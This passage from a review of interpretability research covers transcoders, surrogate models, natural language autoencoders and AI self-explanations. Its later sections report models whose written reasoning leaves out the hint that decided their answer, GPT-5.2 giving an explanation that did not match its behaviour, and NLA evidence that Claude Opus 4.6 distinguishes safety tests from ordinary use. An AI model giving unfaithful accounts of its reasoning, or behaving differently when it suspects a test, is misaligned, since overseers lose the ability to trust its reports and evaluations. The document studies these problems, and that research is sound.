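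The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers for all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four combinations of inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. An attribution graph of this copy would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, but in the original network the answer depends on the first layer's results. Cutting the connection between the original's layers breaks the network. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the original's second step.

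The penalty favours the lookup table because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9 = 3. Nine separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. Some transcoders limit only the number of active features, so writing to more layers adds no penalty.

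The researchers suggest adding up the separate lengths for each layer, so that the early feature's penalty would also be 9. Someone who tried this on a Qwen 3 model commented that it barely changed how the active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of skipped steps in real models

Nobody knows the true steps inside a real language model, so the evidence from such models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders, trained together in the same way, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers. With separate transcoders, they came fairly evenly from all layers.

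The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations. Gemma 2 correctly continues a passage of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the cross-layer graph, this looked like pure memorisation. The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. When the researchers suppressed the verb features in the original model, it answered "selling" instead. The same change had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the original model apparently uses a general step that the cross-layer graph left out.

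This example can be explained in other ways. One commenter said that the transcoder might simply have missed a feature. The researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right about the memorisation, and that the separate transcoders could be showing steps that don't happen in the model. They also point out that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for most of what a language model does.

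Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of skipping. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that the method can find interesting structure, but also hints that the copy may break a calculation down differently from the original.

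In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied the derivative test to real models and their separate transcoders. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity between a transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copied single neurons, and the other features together reached only about 0.05. Some mismatch is expected if Olah is right about superposition, but it's hard to see how superposition could explain a figure this low.

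Most of the other features also depended on the transcoder's random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders for the same layer from different starting points, each with about a million features. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. A researcher who retrained the transcoder could therefore get quite a different graph of the same model.

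They also built a simpler copy by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a small correction to their output. This copy's next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than the transcoder copies' were, even though it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns about a layer apparently doesn't affect the model's answers.

Transcoders still picked out some things that individual neurons did not. For two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Transcoders also separated the colour red from the unrelated meanings that three neurons combined with it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a transformer whose true features are known. The transcoder features' outputs had an average cosine similarity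 of 0.71 with those of the true features, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from that same output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature in a cross-layer transcoder wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the links across layers don't reflect the original model's computation.

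### When the inputs are unfamiliar

Some researchers care about skipped steps only if they lead to wrong predictions. In the XOR example, the lookup table is right for every input the network was built for. One commenter suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1, where the copy and the original would probably differ.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained the transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The first layer's attention computed how deeply each bracket was nested. The second layer's attention used this depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

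Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention by compressing the numbers it uses to compare tokens. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The compressed numbers preserved coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar arrangements but not for new ones, where the original used finer distinctions.

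Another simplification made each token attend only to the token with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Someone who studied the simplified model would instead have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

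The problem also appeared in models trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. Simplifying their attention changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one part of the attention left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in one of the other languages. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time, and suspect that simplifying more of a model at once could make the gaps larger.

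These experiments did not involve transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder that made no errors on its training data could behave differently from the original model on unfamiliar text. Barez and colleagues think cross-layer transcoders still haven't been tested enough on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. They advise researchers to measure how closely the copy matches the particular model on the particular task before drawing strong conclusions from its graphs. Few researchers have used these copies so far, partly because training them takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end AI chip.

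## Should a language model be explained by itself or by another model?

Researchers can build a readable copy of a language model only if they have its weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret for their main models. An outsider who can only send prompts might instead ask the closed model to explain itself, or study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and assume that the closed model works similarly.

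### Studying a closed model through an open one

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far the first approach can work, using eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini). The open model serves as the surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed one. It is no easier to understand than the closed model, but researchers can inspect its internals.

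The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Chlenski and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" by its log-odds:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, ℓ is 1.39. If removing a sentence makes the two answers equally likely, ℓ falls to 0, so the effect of that sentence is 1.39.

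They compared models using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds but only 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Random variation explains little of the disagreement about effects, because repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168.

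Models seem to agree on answers more than on the reasons for them, but part of this gap comes from mixing questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. Two competent models will both give high log-odds to the first kind and low log-odds to the second, which raises r² even if they agree on little else. The gap nearly disappears when the comparison covers only one kind of question, and it reverses when the comparison is further limited to questions both models answer correctly.

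| BoolQ questions compared | Median r² for log-odds | Median r² for effects of removing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows exaggerate the reversal, since selecting questions both models get right narrows the range of log-odds. But the effects of removing sentences agree only moderately in every row, so an analyst can't assume that the sentence that mattered for the open model also mattered for the closed one.

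The open model is a better guide on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the sentence in each passage that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases where it was a good guide.

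### Why attention was a poor guide

Researchers who have an open model's weights can also look at how much attention each part of the text receives. These patterns were very similar across the open models (median r² 0.904). But one model's attention to a sentence had almost no correlation with the effect of removing that sentence from another model's prompt (median r² 0.002).

The geometry of the model's last layer helps to explain this. The log-odds measure how far the final activations point in one particular direction, v, which separates "yes" from "no". If removing a sentence shifts the activations by Δz, the log-odds change by

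Δℓ = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × cos(angle between Δz and v).

A sentence can receive a lot of attention and shift the activations a long way without changing the answer, if the shift is at right angles to v. Attention also doesn't show whether a sentence favours "yes" or "no". Agreement between the open models was high for the length of the shift (median r² 0.843) but low for its angle to v (0.201), and the effect on the answer depends on both.

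Chlenski and colleagues could include a closed model only if its company reports the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI don't report them for the Claude and GPT-5 families, so an outsider can't run even this basic check on those models.

### Explanations from a cheaper model

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. LIME needs about 1,000 queries to explain a single answer, so explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o costs more than $100. To save money, Liu and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on a cheaper model and used the resulting formulas to explain the expensive one. They report over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

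This 90% is relative. Liu and colleagues fit one formula to the cheap model and another to the expensive model, then compare how well each predicts the expensive model's outputs. Suppose GPT-4o's own LIME formula predicts its answers to altered prompts 80% of the time, and the cheap model's formula predicts them 72% of the time. The cheap model's formula then counts as 90% as good, although it is wrong 28% of the time.

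The method also screens out many of the difficult cases. It first tests the surrogate on up to 50 inputs from the task and rejects it if its explanations don't reach 90% of the standard. It then uses the surrogate's explanation only for inputs on which both models give the same answer. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how well an unscreened surrogate would perform.

Chlenski and colleagues included questions on which the models disagreed, and compared the effect of each sentence directly. This test is stricter because formulas that predict about equally well can give different main reasons, as Burger found. So the result doesn't conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, who used their explanations to cut unnecessary examples from GPT-4o's prompts without making its answers worse. A formula only has to predict well for that purpose, but explaining why GPT-4o gave a particular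 answer requires the closer match that Chlenski and colleagues tested.

### Putting activations into words

Companies can examine their own models' activations with transcoders and attribution graphs, but a person still has to label and interpret the features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the activations in English instead.

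A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the model, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. The researchers measure success as

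share of variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the mean activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly.

This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model predicted what a language model would be attending to at that point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for departing far from the style of these summaries. The NLAs recovered 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% after the full training.

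To test whether the words were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The second line, which had ended in "a starving rabbit", now often ended in "mouse" or "house".

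The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Can words identify a state without explaining it?

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this overstates what the training can achieve. The reconstructor needs a description that identifies the right activation, but such a description can be wrong about what the activation does.

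They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second claim wouldn't lower the score, and neither would replacing it with a false one that happened to produce the same reconstruction. Yet the second claim is the one a safety researcher cares about.

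Experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, support the objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose initial training used deliberately false descriptions. After full training, 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible, yet it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to produce this result. Another NLA, trained only on the paragraph about the last word, recovered 67%.

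*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a published NLA for the same model by replacing them one at a time with false alternatives. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims. This figure is a minimum because the test is not very sensitive, but it suggests that most of the reconstruction score comes from the overall subject of the text.

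NLAs for larger models do better on this point. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA for Opus 4.6 was right about the theme of a text 64% of the time and about specific details 24% of the time. The ordinary Qwen NLA made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time, yet it recovered more of the variance (70% versus 61%). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur at several neighbouring words and to distrust single details. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce such errors by reconstructing the source text from the activation and then having a separate model answer questions about it.

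The best evidence for NLAs comes from interventions, and one of these is harder to dismiss than the rhyme experiment. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt which indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting change to the activation at a single point in the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit in the rhyme experiment might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but this edit didn't mention any number for the model to give. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

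Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits have real effects, but reply that the edited word makes the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that we can learn what this activation does only from the model's subsequent behaviour. A misleading word that led to the same activation would have had just as high a reconstruction score. This seems right, but it is an objection to relying on the score rather than to NLAs as such. An analyst can edit the claim that matters, check whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, test the change on the model. Šekrst and Geld recommend a procedure like this, and would label any claim that hasn't passed it as a hypothesis.

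Such hypotheses can be valuable. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

Claims about whether the model recognises a safety test, for example, are harder to confirm independently. NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned testing more often during tests than during ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only tracks artificial wording would follow the same pattern. The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not whether "the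 model believes this is a test" correctly describes it.

### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model they describe. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a copy of a model explains it better than a different model does. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two open models of similar size, to explain both their own original and the other model.

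In one task, the explainer had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a similar sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. In another, the model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. Li and colleagues knew the correct predictions because they had made each change and recorded the result. The table shows how often the explainer was exactly right.

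| Model explained | Change | Trained copy of the same model | Trained copy of the other model | Same model without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Replace activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen | Remove hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama | Replace activations | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama | Remove hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each model's own copy explained it better, so the result can't just mean that one of them was the better explainer. But the models had almost no ability to do this before training (last column). The trained copy is also a second model with changed weights, so even this "self-explanation" comes from a kind of surrogate.

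The advantage may depend more on the explainer being similar to the model it explains than on the two being the same model. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe which texts activate particular features of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, while two close relatives, the earlier Llama-3-8B and a version trained to follow instructions, each scored 77. Qwen scored 70. When the model to explain was Gemma-2-9B, its own copy scored 43 and its instruction-following version scored 57. Similarly, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest of four models.

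It is also unclear how much the explainers use the activations. In the first task, Qwen's copy still scored 59.9% when the researchers hid the replacement activations from it, more than Llama's copy scored with them. A copy may do well partly because it tends to answer questions as the original does.

### Tests of ordinary self-explanations

Most people who ask a model for its reasons are using one without this special training. Mayne and colleagues, who found that such explanations help other models to predict the first model's answers, scored them by the share of the possible improvement they provide:

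gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predicting model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that a closely related model might explain a model just as well as the model explains itself.

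In these tests, the readers of the explanations were language models too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such readers may largely ignore an explanation and predict whatever answer seems right to them, which can produce high agreement even when the explanation doesn't help. Mayne and colleagues avoid much of this problem by subtracting the accuracy readers reach without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that self-explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers, though the size of the benefit depended heavily on how they constructed the test questions.

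### Why written reasoning can be wrong

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show how they reached the answer, because training can reward a correct answer whether or not the written steps produced it. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the model often gave the same answer.

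A model's explanation can also leave out what determined its answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and others, models followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Li and colleagues took their hint task from that study and found that asking their untrained Qwen model directly didn't help. The model predicted a different answer without the hint in only 8.6% of cases, although they had designed the test so that the hint made a difference in about half.

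Newer models can also give misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would avoid intervening. This explanation was clear and consistent with the choice. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, while all five models that had read the explanation predicted it would continue straight. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.
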